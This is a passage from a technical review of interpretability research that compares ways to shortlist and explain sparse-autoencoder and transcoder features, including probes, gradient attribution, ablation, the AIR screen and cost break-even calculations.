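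Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, but may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know.

A probe doesn't need many features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports results for classifiers on four text-sorting tasks, each using 20 features chosen from a dictionary of at least 2,048. Their average accuracy was between 74% and 81%, depending on the subject model, compared with 46% to 48% for 20 random features and 79% to 86% for the full activations.

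Probes have three limitations. First, a feature can carry information about the label that the model doesn't use. Second, the lasso tends to keep one of several near-identical features and drop the rest, so a feature's absence from the shortlist is only weak evidence that it is irrelevant. Third, a pattern that runs in opposite directions in two groups of texts can cancel out when the groups are pooled. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) offers a remedy for the third problem. Its selection step accepts any statistical model, so researchers can control for variables such as the time period when selecting features.

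#### Naming before or after the probe

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) uses probes on features of Llama 3.1 8B to predict clinical trial outcomes, such as whether a trial will finish or stop early. The main pipeline names features before the probe selects among them. A language model named 11,082 features, and for 1,772 of them a second model could use the name to identify the passages on which the feature was active. The probe for trial completion kept 162 of these, about one in 68 of all the features named.

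This order suits the purpose because the probe's findings go to another language model as written evidence, where a feature without a reliable name would be useless. The cost is also spread over five prediction tasks, whose probes each use between 40 and 222 named features.

Shen also tried selecting features before naming them. To predict how many participants a trial will enrol, a preliminary probe picked 474 features for the language model to name. Even with up to three attempts per feature, only 107 names passed, and 66 of those features already had a verified name. Removing the 107 names changed the average error from 363.4 participants to 364.5, so the extra naming made almost no difference. In a separate comparison on trial completion, 46% of probe-selected features got a passing name, against 25% of neurons and 20% of random directions. A team that discards features without a reliable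 name would probably lose much of a shortlist chosen this way.

### Gradient attribution in PIE

Gradient attribution estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular answer. It does this for all features at once, without switching any of them off. Chen and colleagues' method, PIE, uses it to choose transcoder features.

The method needs pairs of prompts. One task is to complete sentences such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", where the right answer is "Arthur". The second prompt in each pair is a corrupted version that no longer leads to the same answer. For feature *f* at token position *t*, the score is

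$$S_{\text{FAP}}(f,t) = \sum_s \bigl(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\bigr)^{\top} \nabla_{h_s(t)} \mathcal{L}$$

The term Δ*a*<sub>f</sub>(*t*) is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts. Multiplying it by *W*<sub>f</sub><sup>(s)</sup>, the direction the feature adds at a later point *s* in the model, gives the change in what the feature contributes there. The gradient of the metric ℒ measures how sensitive the answer is to a change at that point. The sum covers every point the feature contributes to.

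For example, if a feature's activation is 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and each unit of activation raises the preference for "Arthur" by 0.4, its score is 0.8. On each prompt, PIE keeps the *K* occurrences with the largest absolute scores. It then combines the lists from all prompts and explains each distinct feature once.

The score is a first-order estimate. It treats the model as if it were linear around the original prompt and each feature as if it acted alone, so it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with others. PIE has an optional second step, FAP-Synergy, for features near the cutoff. It measures how much of the behaviour a borderline feature *b* and an already selected feature *c* recover together, and subtracts what each recovers alone:

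$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = \mathcal{M}(\{b,c\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{b\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{c\})$$

If each feature alone recovers 0.1 and the pair recovers 0.5, the synergy is 0.3. For each borderline feature, PIE samples eight selected partners and divides the median synergy by the partners' median individual effect. It sets negative ratios to zero, multiplies the ratio by three and adds it to the feature's standardized attribution score.

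In one case, the reranking recovered a Llama feature that fires on words starting with "J". The feature had fallen just below the cutoff, but it strengthened a later feature for given names (a synergy of 0.156).

### How much of the behaviour the shortlist keeps

Chen and colleagues tested the rankings on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. Besides the names task, they used one in which the model continues the documentation of a Python function. They ran each model with only the selected transcoder features and compared its predictions for the next token with those of the full model, using the KL divergence

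$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_v p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the full and the restricted model give to token *v*. Identical predictions give 0. Each cell of the table shows the average divergence with 50, 100 and 200 feature occurrences per prompt.

| Ranking | Llama, names | Gemma, names | Llama, Python | Gemma, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59 / 1.52 / 1.32 | 1.29 / 1.25 / 1.18 | 0.88 / 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.43 / 0.43 |
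| One feature at a time | 1.26 / 1.24 / 1.22 | 0.81 / 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.39 |
| Relevance patching | 1.32 / 1.15 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.55 | 0.42 / 0.37 / 0.31 |
| Gradient attribution | 1.33 / 1.13 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.69 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.36 / 0.30 |
| Gradient attribution, reranked | 1.22 / 1.12 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.68 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.36 / 0.29 |

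Relevance patching is similar to gradient attribution but replaces the gradients with another measure of relevance. The two perform almost equally well with 100 or more features. Reranking with relevance patching helps at 50 features, where it lowers the divergence for Llama on the names task from 1.33 to 1.22, a much larger gap than chance would produce over 2,000 prompts. At 100 features the gain is 0.01 or less, so most teams could skip the reranking unless they want a very short list.

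The absolute numbers are less impressive than the ranking. A divergence of 1.12 means that, on a weighted geometric average, the restricted Llama assigns the full model's tokens only about a third of their original probability. The 100 features recover only about 35% of Llama's preference for the right name, while 800 features recover 76%. In a tuning run on 500 prompts from the names task, keeping only 100 features changed the model's top prediction 45% of the time. Explaining 100 features per prompt describes the largest contributions to the behaviour but leaves much of it out.

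Very short lists can also drop whole parts of the mechanism. For the sentence about Arthur and Ruby, the feature that fires on the "and" between the two names is in the 100-feature list with or without the reranking, but in neither of the 50-feature lists.

#### Are 100 selected features worth 4,000 random ones?

Chen and colleagues also drew features at random from those active on each prompt. They needed about 4,000 random features to match the divergence they reached with 100 features chosen by gradient attribution. They conclude that the vast majority of active features are causally irrelevant.

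Their other results don't support so strong a conclusion. Going from 100 to 800 selected features cuts Llama's divergence on the names task from 1.13 to 0.22, which means many of the 700 added features must matter. Random choice is also a very weak baseline. A random draw of 4,000 includes about 96% of the active occurrences on an average Llama prompt.

Activation size is a fairer baseline because it is just as easy to use. Interpolation between the published results shows that matching 100 features chosen by gradient attribution takes about 360 to 800 features ranked by activation size, depending on the model and the task. Against this baseline, gradient attribution makes the shortlist four to eight times shorter, which is still a large gain for one extra backward pass per prompt.

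### Ablating one feature at a time

The most direct test of whether a feature matters is to remove it, or replace its activation, and see what changes. This test seems like the standard for judging estimates that use less compute, but it needs a separate forward pass for every active feature, which meant more than 4,000 per prompt in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

In practice it works well only at the very top of the ranking. With 50 features per prompt, it does about as well as the reranked gradient method, but adding more features hardly improves the results. On the names task, Llama's divergence falls only from 1.26 with 50 features to 1.13 with 800.

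Removing features one at a time can hide their importance because some features are redundant. Llama has one feature for words starting with "J" and another for the name "Jacob", and their negative synergy (-0.375) suggests that they carry overlapping information. If only one is removed, the other can partly make up for it, so neither appears important. On an average prompt, only 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect on their own. The rest tie at zero, so the ranking is effectively random beyond about 200 features. Gradient attribution avoids these ties because it gives a feature a score even when the rest of the model would compensate for its removal.

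The difference in running time, about 200 GPU-hours against 24 for gradient attribution, is smaller than expected from the number of passes. Ranking by activation size also took about 24 GPU-hours, so most of that time must go to work that all the methods share. A team therefore saves very little time by choosing activation size over gradients.

#### When damage points to artifacts

Ablation can also make features look more important than they are. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* traces the problem to a few activation values that are far larger than the rest. In the middle layers of the ten language models tested, these values put between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in activations along a single direction.

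A sparse autoencoder can reproduce this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose remaining parts cancel out. Some common training methods don't favour the first solution, and each training run produces its own set of partly aligned features. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and does a lot of damage, although the feature may represent nothing in particular.

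In five strongly affected models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, between 44 and 48 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with between 19 and 27 of 50 random features. An explainer given only the most damaging features would mostly describe features that happened to arise in one training run.

Teams can avoid most of this without retraining the dictionary. They can calculate the squared cosine between each feature's direction and the dominant direction, then exclude every feature that scores 0.01 or more, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features. Of the 50 most damaging features that remain, 77.5% to 96% have a counterpart in another run. The corrected list is also more useful for changing behaviour. When the researchers picked five features from the top 50 to switch Pythia 1.4B between "is" and "are", the correction raised the success rate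 from 0% to 32%.

The two Gemma 2 models didn't have the problem, and neither did dictionaries trained with a penalty on the total size of the activations. Choosing features with a probe also seems safe, because correcting the dictionary changed average probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model tested.

### Testing the savings

Chen and colleagues report 119-fold and 106-fold savings compared with explaining the whole dictionary. For a single prompt, explaining 100 features costs 42 times less than explaining every active feature in Llama, and 52 times less in Gemma.

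The per-prompt figures follow from the cap, so choosing 100 features at random would save just as much. A cap of 800 keeps far more of the behaviour, but the saving is then at most 5-fold for Llama and 6.5-fold for Gemma.

The figures for the whole dictionary depend heavily on reusing explanations across prompts. The 2,000 prompts for the names task come from templates with different names and objects filled in, so the same features keep recurring. A more varied set of prompts would probably need more explanations. Including the GPU time for screening lowers the 119-fold saving to about 107-fold, or to about 61-fold if the team screens by ablation.

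The claim that reranking saves a further 33% is the weakest. It rests on a comparison in which 50 reranked features per prompt matched the divergence of 75 ordinary ones. But the cost depends on the number of different features across all prompts, not the number per prompt. If most of the extra 25 are also selected for other prompts, dropping them saves little. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of different features at 50 or 75 per prompt. The total cost at 100 features per prompt is $103, so even a 33% saving would be at most about $34.

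### Are important features easier to explain?

If important features were also easier to explain, a relevance screen would improve the average explanation as well as cut the cost. Chen and colleagues expected this, and some of their evidence supports it. One of their scores, clarity, is high when texts written from the explanation alone activate the feature more than control texts do. For Llama on the Python task, average clarity is 0.77 with 50 reranked features per prompt and 0.64 with 100. Across every ranking they scored, in both models, average clarity falls by 0.10 to 0.16 when the number of features rises from 50 to 100. Features lower in the ranking therefore seem harder to explain. But the tables compare only different ways of selecting important features and include no random ones, so they can't show whether important features are easier to explain than ordinary ones.

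*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes that comparison, and the answer is no. The table compares detection results for the 100 most damaging features and the 100 random ones in eight models. Each number is the chance that the scorer rated an active excerpt above an inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns are for dictionaries retrained without the dominant direction.

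| Subject model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, retrained | Random, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
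| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the first five models, explanations of the most damaging features were often little better than guesses. Retraining removed most of the gap between important and random features, but the important ones still scored no higher in any of the eight models. When the explainer and the scorer swapped roles, the important features scored slightly higher than random ones in two models and lower in the other six.

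Llama's original dictionary is the one exception in the table, but its high score may not be a good sign. Its artifacts fire almost only at the very start of a text, which makes them easy to describe and predict. After retraining, the score for the most damaging features fell from 0.84 to 0.74.

The two papers measure importance differently. PIE ranks features by their effect on one narrow task, while the damage ranking uses how much worse the model predicts text in general. Features tied to a narrow task may well be easier to describe. Andrylie and colleagues found that features more specific to one language tended to get higher explanation scores, though they didn't rank features by importance. For now, a team that screens for relevance should expect a fair number of its chosen features to get poor explanations and keep some of the budget for testing them.

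## Screening for features that can be explained

A team also wastes money when it explains features that no explainer can describe well. A second kind of screen is meant to identify these features in advance, without calling a large model. Like any screen, it saves money only if it costs less than the explanations and tests it avoids.

At Chen and colleagues' unit cost of 2.35 cents, a screen that removes a fifth of the features saves money if it costs less than 0.47 cents per feature screened. Most of the screens below cost far less. It is harder to tell whether they remove the right features, because their designers have rarely checked how well an explainer would have done on the features they removed.

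### Filters on how often a feature fires

The pass over the corpus already records how often each feature fires, so filtering by activation frequency requires no extra pass. The filter first removes dead features, which never fire, although Paulo and colleagues found that many of these are dead on only one corpus.

Some features fire too rarely to supply a full set of evidence examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, required at least 15 examples per feature in 2 million tokens. They also cut each example to about 21 tokens and dropped any feature that was inactive on more than a tenth of its shortened examples. Together, the two rules removed 79% of the features in million-feature dictionaries.

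Larger dictionaries lose more features because each one tends to fire less often. In the million-feature dictionary that Tian and colleagues studied most closely, about 107 features are active per token, so the average feature fires on 0.01% of tokens, or about 200 times in 2 million. In the much smaller dictionaries of *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), the median feature fired on 0.24% to 1.10% of tokens, or at least 4,800 times in 2 million. A team that needs rare features should probably collect more text before dropping any, because the pass over the text costs much less than the explanations.

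#### The RouteSAE rule

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, screen features by how strongly they activate as well as how often. Their dictionary, RouteSAE, draws on several layers of the subject model, and a small router picks one layer for each token. They ran 10 million tokens through Llama 3.2 1B and kept only excerpts on which a feature's activation exceeded 15. For each distinct token that activated the feature, they kept the two strongest excerpts. They then dropped every feature with fewer than four excerpts left.

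The table compares the filters. The last four rows apply the RouteSAE rule to different designs of dictionary, each with 16,384 features.

| Filter | Dictionary | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires in 10 million tokens | Gemma 2 9B, 131,072 features | 15% |
| Too rare, or silent on shortened examples | 4,000 to 65,000 features | 35% |
| Same | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features | 51% |
| Same | Gemma 2 2B, 1 million features | 79% |
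| Fewer than four strong excerpts | RouteSAE | roughly 75% |
| Same | TopK | roughly 80% |
| Same | ReLU and gated | roughly 90% |
| Same | Crosscoder | 99% |

A higher threshold left fewer features but raised their average interpretability, which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5. Some of that gain may not be real, because GPT-4o was given only the excerpts that passed the threshold. Raising the threshold therefore also hid the weaker activity where features tend to be least consistent.

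Shi and colleagues suspect that 15 is the wrong threshold for the crosscoder. A crosscoder has a separate encoder for every layer and adds up their outputs, so its activations are on a different scale. Only about 200 of the crosscoder's features passed, yet their average rating of 3.9 was close to that of the TopK features. A team that borrows the rule should set the threshold separately for each dictionary, for example at a fixed percentile of its activations.

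The rule also seems to reject some of the features that are easiest to explain. It allows at most two excerpts per distinct token, so a feature that fires on a single token can never reach four, even though a program could label it without help.

#### Very dense features

Dense features are usually defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows that their density comes from the model and not from the training of the dictionary, though they have often been treated as training noise. The researchers deleted the directions that dense features occupy from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary contained hardly any dense features, whereas deleting the directions of as many ordinary features did not have this effect.

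Some dense features have simple meanings, such as the distance from the start of a sentence. Others seem to change meaning from one text to the next. One pair of opposed features appeared to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs, a judge could nearly always match the result to examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, the judge found 53% to 80% of cases unclear. An explainer that reads excerpts from forty different documents would be unlikely to find a correct explanation for such a feature.

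Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, so a 10% cutoff removes many hard cases. But it saves little money. Their counts imply about 105 dense features in the layer 25 dictionary, at most 0.7% of the total, and explaining all of them at 2.35 cents each would cost about $2.50.

### AIR: measuring what the excerpts have in common

Frequency says nothing about whether a feature's excerpts share a theme. AIR, the Auto-Interpretability Router, tries to measure this directly. Its author described it in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *not all features are created equal*. The procedure has six steps:

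1. Take the ten excerpts on which the feature is most active, without duplicates, and find the most active token in each.
2. Cut out several windows of text: that token alone, the token before it, the token after it, and a short, a medium and a long stretch around it. Add two lists of tokens that don't come from the excerpts, namely the ones the feature makes the model more likely to produce next and the ones it makes less likely.
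3. Turn each piece of text into a vector with a sentence embedder, a small model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
4. Score every window for how similar the feature's pieces are to one another and how generic they are.
5. Send only the pieces from the best-scoring window to the explainer, with a short fixed prompt.
6. In the filtered version, skip the feature altogether if its best score is below a threshold, or if the best window is one of the two token lists.

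The scoring in step 4 uses two averages. If *v*<sub>j</sub> is the vector for the piece from excerpt *j*, and *c* is the average direction of the pieces from all features, they have the form

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\cos(v_j, v_k)}{\sum_{j<k} w_{jk}}, \qquad \text{genericness} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \cos(v_j, c)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where the *w*'s are weights. AIR compares each average with its values for random sets of excerpts and expresses the difference in standard deviations. A window scores well if its pieces are much more alike than chance would make them and not much more generic.

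The embedders use very little compute. The larger embedders in the test have about 0.6 billion parameters, so they do less than 1% as much arithmetic per token as a 70-billion-parameter explainer.

#### The test on 500 features

The author drew 500 random features from the transcoders for Gemma 3 27B, which have about 16 million features over 62 layers. Each feature needed at least 20 activating excerpts, which mildly filtered the sample by frequency. Every feature got 11 explanations, nine from AIR with different embedders and one from each of two standard prompts. The first, OpenAI's older prompt, lists each token with its activation. The second, from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has the explainer try four methods in turn and reason toward an answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote all the explanations and scored them by fuzzing, with ten positive and ten negative excerpts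 per feature.

AIR scored slightly higher on average than the Neuronpedia prompt, the better of the two standard prompts. That score comes from the best of nine embedders, so it slightly overstates AIR's performance, but AIR beat both prompts with every embedder. It also used a ninth as many tokens per explanation as the Neuronpedia prompt and a sixtieth as many as OpenAI's.

Some of that saving comes from AIR's prompt and answers rather than the embedder. The prompt is shorter, without worked examples or reasoning, and the answers average fewer than five tokens. The experiment has no condition that combines the short prompt with a fixed window, so it can't show how much the choice of window contributes.

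The saving also does not reduce the cost of testing. If explanations cost a ninth as much, Chen and colleagues' cost per feature would fall from 2.35 cents to about 1.5, and Andrylie and colleagues' from 9.3 cents to 8.4. Skipping a feature saves the cost of both the explanation and the test, so in an expensive pipeline, step 6 could save more than the shorter prompts.

#### Coffee, tea and big O

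One of the 500 features fires only on a slash, and only in the phrase "coffee/tea". Under the Neuronpedia prompt, the explainer must first check whether the most active tokens are all the same and, if so, answer with that token. It did so, interpreted the slash as "or" and scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. AIR classified a lone slash as too generic and used the short window instead. Given that window, the same explainer wrote "coffee or tea, case insensitive", which scored 0.9.

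The method failed on a feature for big-O notation, which computer scientists use to describe how an algorithm's running time grows. This time the method chose the single-token window, so the explainer received only a series of O's and described them as exclamations of surprise or uncertainty. The Neuronpedia prompt produced "O", and both scores were close to chance. AIR should have treated the letter as generic, as it did the slash, but a lone O is probably rare enough among most-active tokens to look distinctive.

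Other features have no visible pattern in any window. The post's example fires on African history, database documentation, Python code and tourist guides to Venice. The Neuronpedia prompt produced the explanation "hashtags" for it. Its low AIR scores would have kept it from being sent to the explainer. The author suggests passing such features to people or stronger models.

#### Why the filtered average is higher

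The filtered version of AIR had a much higher average than any other method, but filtering would have raised its average even if no explanation had improved. For example, if 400 of the 500 features score 0.75 and the other 100 score 0.50, leaving out the weaker 100 raises the average from 0.70 to 0.75.

The author concedes that this might look like cheating but considers it legitimate, because AIR can screen out a hopeless feature before anyone pays for an explanation, while the Neuronpedia prompt screens and explains in the same call. This is a good reason to use the filter to save money, but it doesn't make the averages comparable, because the standard prompts had to explain every feature. A fair comparison would score all the methods on the features that AIR keeps.

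The higher average is still encouraging because it means the dropped features tended to score worse than the others. The post doesn't report how many of the dropped features would have received a good explanation anyway, which a team needs to know to judge the filter's recall. The standard prompts' scores for those features would give a first estimate, and the author has published the data.

A coherence score can also be too high if it uses only the strongest excerpts. *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature*, an earlier post by AIR's author, describes a feature whose top three excerpts are all about selling on Redbubble, a website for printed merchandise. The fourth is from what looks like a honey shop, the seventh is a note about a software fix and the eighth is about an Indian bandit. In the post's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 40 features from their top five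 excerpts, and the labels scored close to chance on the next ten. AIR embeds the top ten, which helps, but including excerpts that activate the feature more weakly would make the score more reliable.

### Measuring interpretability without an explanation

A low explanation score can mean that the feature is incoherent or that the explainer did a poor job. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) try to remove this ambiguity by adapting existing tests so that they don't require an explanation. In a simple intruder test, for example, a judge reads four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and picks the odd one out. This should be easy if the feature is coherent, and a judge who guesses is right a fifth of the time.

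Such a test could work as a screen with a language model as the judge, but only for an expensive pipeline. Ten rounds with 32-token excerpts and an assumed 400 tokens of instructions take 5,600 input tokens. Including the answers, that costs about 0.16 cents at GPT-5 mini's prices. If the pipeline costs 2.35 cents per feature, the test would pay for itself by removing 7% of the features. But 0.16 cents is more than twice the cost of an explanation by Llama 3.1 70B, so a team with a cheap explainer would do better to write the explanation and test it. Ten rounds also give only a rough estimate, since a feature on which the judge succeeds 70% of the time will often score anywhere from 5 to 9 out of 10.

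#### Feature sensitivity

Tian and colleagues measure how reliably a feature fires on new text that resembles its known examples. They show GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating excerpts and have it write ten similar ones in a single call. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. They don't give the model an explanation of the feature. When they tried adding one, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

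The measure seems sound. People compared new texts on which the feature had not fired with real activating examples, and rated 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the real ones. The figure for genuine activating examples was 83%.

Sensitivity would make a poor screen, however. Across 2,061 features of Gemma 2 2B, its correlation with an automated interpretability score was only 0.24, so it accounts for about 6% of the variation in the score. The true relationship may be somewhat stronger. The interpretability scores are noisy, since most features with high sensitivity and a low score looked interpretable on inspection. With the same model, the screen would also cost more than the explanations it was meant to avoid, because ten texts of about 20 tokens require roughly 200 output tokens, compared with 30 for a typical explanation.

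Sensitivity is more useful as a check on features that already have a label. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. A feature labelled "harmful requests" could be one of these and miss most harmful requests. These 82 are about 6% of the high-scoring features, although the forum post *automating interpretability with agents* cites the study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity.

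### Labels that need no language model

A program can write the labels for some features. In *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) labelled the 131,072 features in a dictionary for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. They ran 83.5 million tokens of mathematics problems and solutions through the model and labelled each feature with the five distinct tokens on which it was most active. The labels cost practically nothing beyond the pass over the text.

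This gave 99.0% of the features a label, but that figure measures coverage, not accuracy, because any feature that fires gets a label. The remaining 1% never fired. Label quality varies a lot. One label is "3, 75, 36, 4, 30", which clearly suggests numbers. Another, for the most active feature in the first 100 tokens of a sample solution, is "sides, ors, have, one, frog". The word "frog" probably comes from a word problem, since labels of this kind can only contain words from the corpus.

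Token labels should work better in larger dictionaries. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that small GPT-2 dictionaries are too small to include features for individual tokens, while in the largest ones features do represent specific tokens. Labels from a language model also cost the most for large dictionaries. But token labels can't explain every feature, since the label for the coffee/tea feature would be just a slash.

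A pattern of several tokens can include the context. Tian and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that fits n-grams (short sequences of tokens) to a feature's activating examples and allows wildcards in some positions. One such pattern would be "as [any word] as possible." For the coffee/tea feature, the pattern is the phrase itself.

A program can test a pattern exactly, unlike a sentence. It can search the corpus for every match and measure, without a scorer, the share of matches where the feature fires and the share of the feature's activations that the pattern covers. A pipeline could therefore try a pattern on every feature, accept the label if both shares are high, and use an explainer only for the rest. Passing this test wouldn't show that a feature is interesting, though, because many features in Bricken and colleagues' model with shuffled weights also fired on a single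 token and would have passed easily.

### Features that are best described by their effects

The main objection to all these screens is that they judge a feature by the text that activates it. Some features can be understood only from what they cause the model to write, and a screen based on input text will discard many of them as incoherent.

Paulo and colleagues found such features when they developed intervention scoring, which changes a feature's activation while the model is running and checks whether an explanation fits the effect on the output. This test accounted for features that the tests based on input text had missed, including the reputation feature described earlier. A screen that predicted detection scores perfectly would have ranked that feature low.

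The filtered version of AIR goes further and removes such features on purpose, skipping every feature whose best window is a list of promoted or suppressed tokens because the author expects it to do badly in fuzzing. But fuzzing is just an unsuitable test for these features, which have a coherent pattern by AIR's own measure and which the unfiltered version explains from the token lists. EleutherAI's delphi library has a similar limitation because, as *automating interpretability with agents* points out, it doesn't examine which tokens a feature promotes.

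#### A second screen for output features

A screen for these features can start from the dictionary's weights, without any text. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction *d*<sub>f</sub> by the model's unembedding matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, which converts the final activations into a score for every possible next token, gives

$$\ell_f = W_U\, d_f$$

The feature directly promotes the tokens with the largest entries in ℓ<sub>f</sub> and suppresses those with the most negative entries. Computing ℓ<sub>f</sub> for Gemma 2 9B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, takes about 1.8 billion operations per feature. The GPU in the earlier cost estimate could process all 5.5 million features in under two minutes.

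The screen then needs a test for whether the list is coherent. Sun and colleagues used a very simple one, keeping a feature if at least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes most, or 90 of the 100 it suppresses most, began with the same letter. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 114 features passed. One of them fires on 16% of all tokens, and 98 of its 100 top tokens begin with R. Its excerpts would look like a random sample of text, and a filter on dense features would remove it, along with 20 of the others. A team could apply AIR's similarity score to the token lists to find themes other than spelling.

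The weights show only a feature's direct effect on the next token. The method is therefore most useful in the last layers, because later layers can transform an earlier feature's contribution. It can still fail for late features. Sun and colleagues found some that barely change which token is most likely but change how confident the prediction is, and their token lists are mostly meaningless. These features lie largely in directions that barely affect the unembedding matrix's output, and they make up 40% of the dense features in layer 25.

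Finding features that affect the output takes an experiment on the running model. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) describes GradSAE, which uses gradients to identify the most influential ones. In a test on Llama 3 8B, performance dropped substantially when the researchers masked the most influential features and hardly at all when they masked the least influential. Ranking features this way can narrow the list to those worth steering one by one, though an influential feature isn't necessarily explainable.

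A feature should reach the shortlist if it passes either screen, and the pipeline should record which one it passed. If the pattern is in the excerpts, the explainer should read excerpts and the scorer can use detection or fuzzing. If the pattern is in the output, the explainer needs the token list or samples of steered text, and the explanation needs an intervention test. That test is likely to take more compute per feature, since the subject model has to generate new text each time.

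## How long the shortlist should be, and what it misses

Raising a screen's threshold makes the shortlist shorter and less expensive, but it also drops more of the features the team is looking for. The best length depends mainly on how much one missed feature matters. The team also needs to estimate how many it has missed, which it can do only by explaining some of the features the screen rejected.

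### The break-even condition

The earlier condition for a screen to save money can be written per feature. If the dictionary has *N* features, the shortlist has *K*, screening costs *s* per feature, and explaining and testing cost *c* per feature, the condition is

$$sN < c\,(N-K)$$

This condition is easy to meet. At Chen and colleagues' unit cost of 2.35 cents, a screen that keeps 3% of the features can cost up to 2.28 cents per feature and still save money. But a program that kept 3% of the features at random would also save money, and it would find only about 3% of the features the team wanted.

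A better condition includes what the screen finds. Let π be the share of features that are wanted, *r* the screen's recall, and *f* its false-positive rate, the share of unwanted features that pass. The shortlist then has

$$K = N\,\bigl[\pi r + (1-\pi) f\bigr]$$

features. Each wanted feature found costs (*sN* + *cK*)/(π*rN*) with the screen and *c*/π without it. The screen makes each find cheaper when

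$$s < c\,(1-\pi)(r-f)$$

A screen that selects features at random passes wanted and unwanted ones at the same rate, so *r* equals *f*, the right-hand side is zero, and the screen never saves more than it costs.

### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. The dictionary has 131,072 features, the size Paulo and colleagues used for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, and 1% of them are wanted. The screen has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Explaining and testing a feature costs $0.0235 and always reveals whether it is wanted. The screen costs almost nothing.

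| | Explain everything | Explain the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Features explained | 131,072 | about 3,640 |
| Cost | $3,080 | $86 |
| Wanted features found | 1,311 | 1,049 |
| Wanted features missed | 0 | 262 |
| Cost per wanted feature found | $2.35 | $0.08 |

The shortlist saves $2,995 but misses 262 wanted features, a saving of about $11 per missed feature. If a wanted feature is worth more than that to the team, explaining every feature is better than using this shortlist.

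The saving of $11 per lost feature rises and falls with the unit cost. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) puts the cost of an agent that revises its explanations over four rounds at $0.006 per feature with a small model and under $0.13 with frontier models. At those prices, the saving per lost feature would be about $3 with the small model and up to $63 with frontier models.

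#### When the wanted features are common

Screening saves less money as the wanted features become more common. In the table, recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 2%. The last column shows the most a screen can cost per feature before it stops lowering the cost of finding each wanted feature.

| Share wanted | Shortlist | Cost per find, screened | Cost per find, unscreened | Highest useful screening cost |
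|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,724 | $0.61 | $23.50 | 1.83 cents |
| 1% | 3,644 | $0.08 | $2.35 | 1.81 cents |
| 10% | 12,845 | $0.029 | $0.235 | 1.65 cents |
| 50% | 53,740 | $0.024 | $0.047 | 0.92 cents |
| 90% | 94,634 | $0.024 | $0.026 | 0.18 cents |

Screening for relevant features can therefore save far more than screening for explainable ones. Few features matter to any one behaviour, but in many dictionaries a large share can be explained reasonably well. If 90% of the features were worth keeping, an intruder test at 0.16 cents per feature would save barely more than it cost.

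#### Moving the threshold

To see the effect of a different threshold, suppose the screen's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for wanted features and one for unwanted ones, spaced so that one threshold gives the worked example's recall and false-positive rate. The last column shows the cost of each additional wanted feature compared with the row above.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Shortlist | Cost | Missed | Cost per additional find |
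|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 51% | 924 | $22 | 646 | |
| 2% | 80% | 3,644 | $86 | 262 | $0.17 |
| 10% | 95% | 14,217 | $334 | 70 | $1.29 |
| 20% | 98% | 27,237 | $640 | 26 | $7 |
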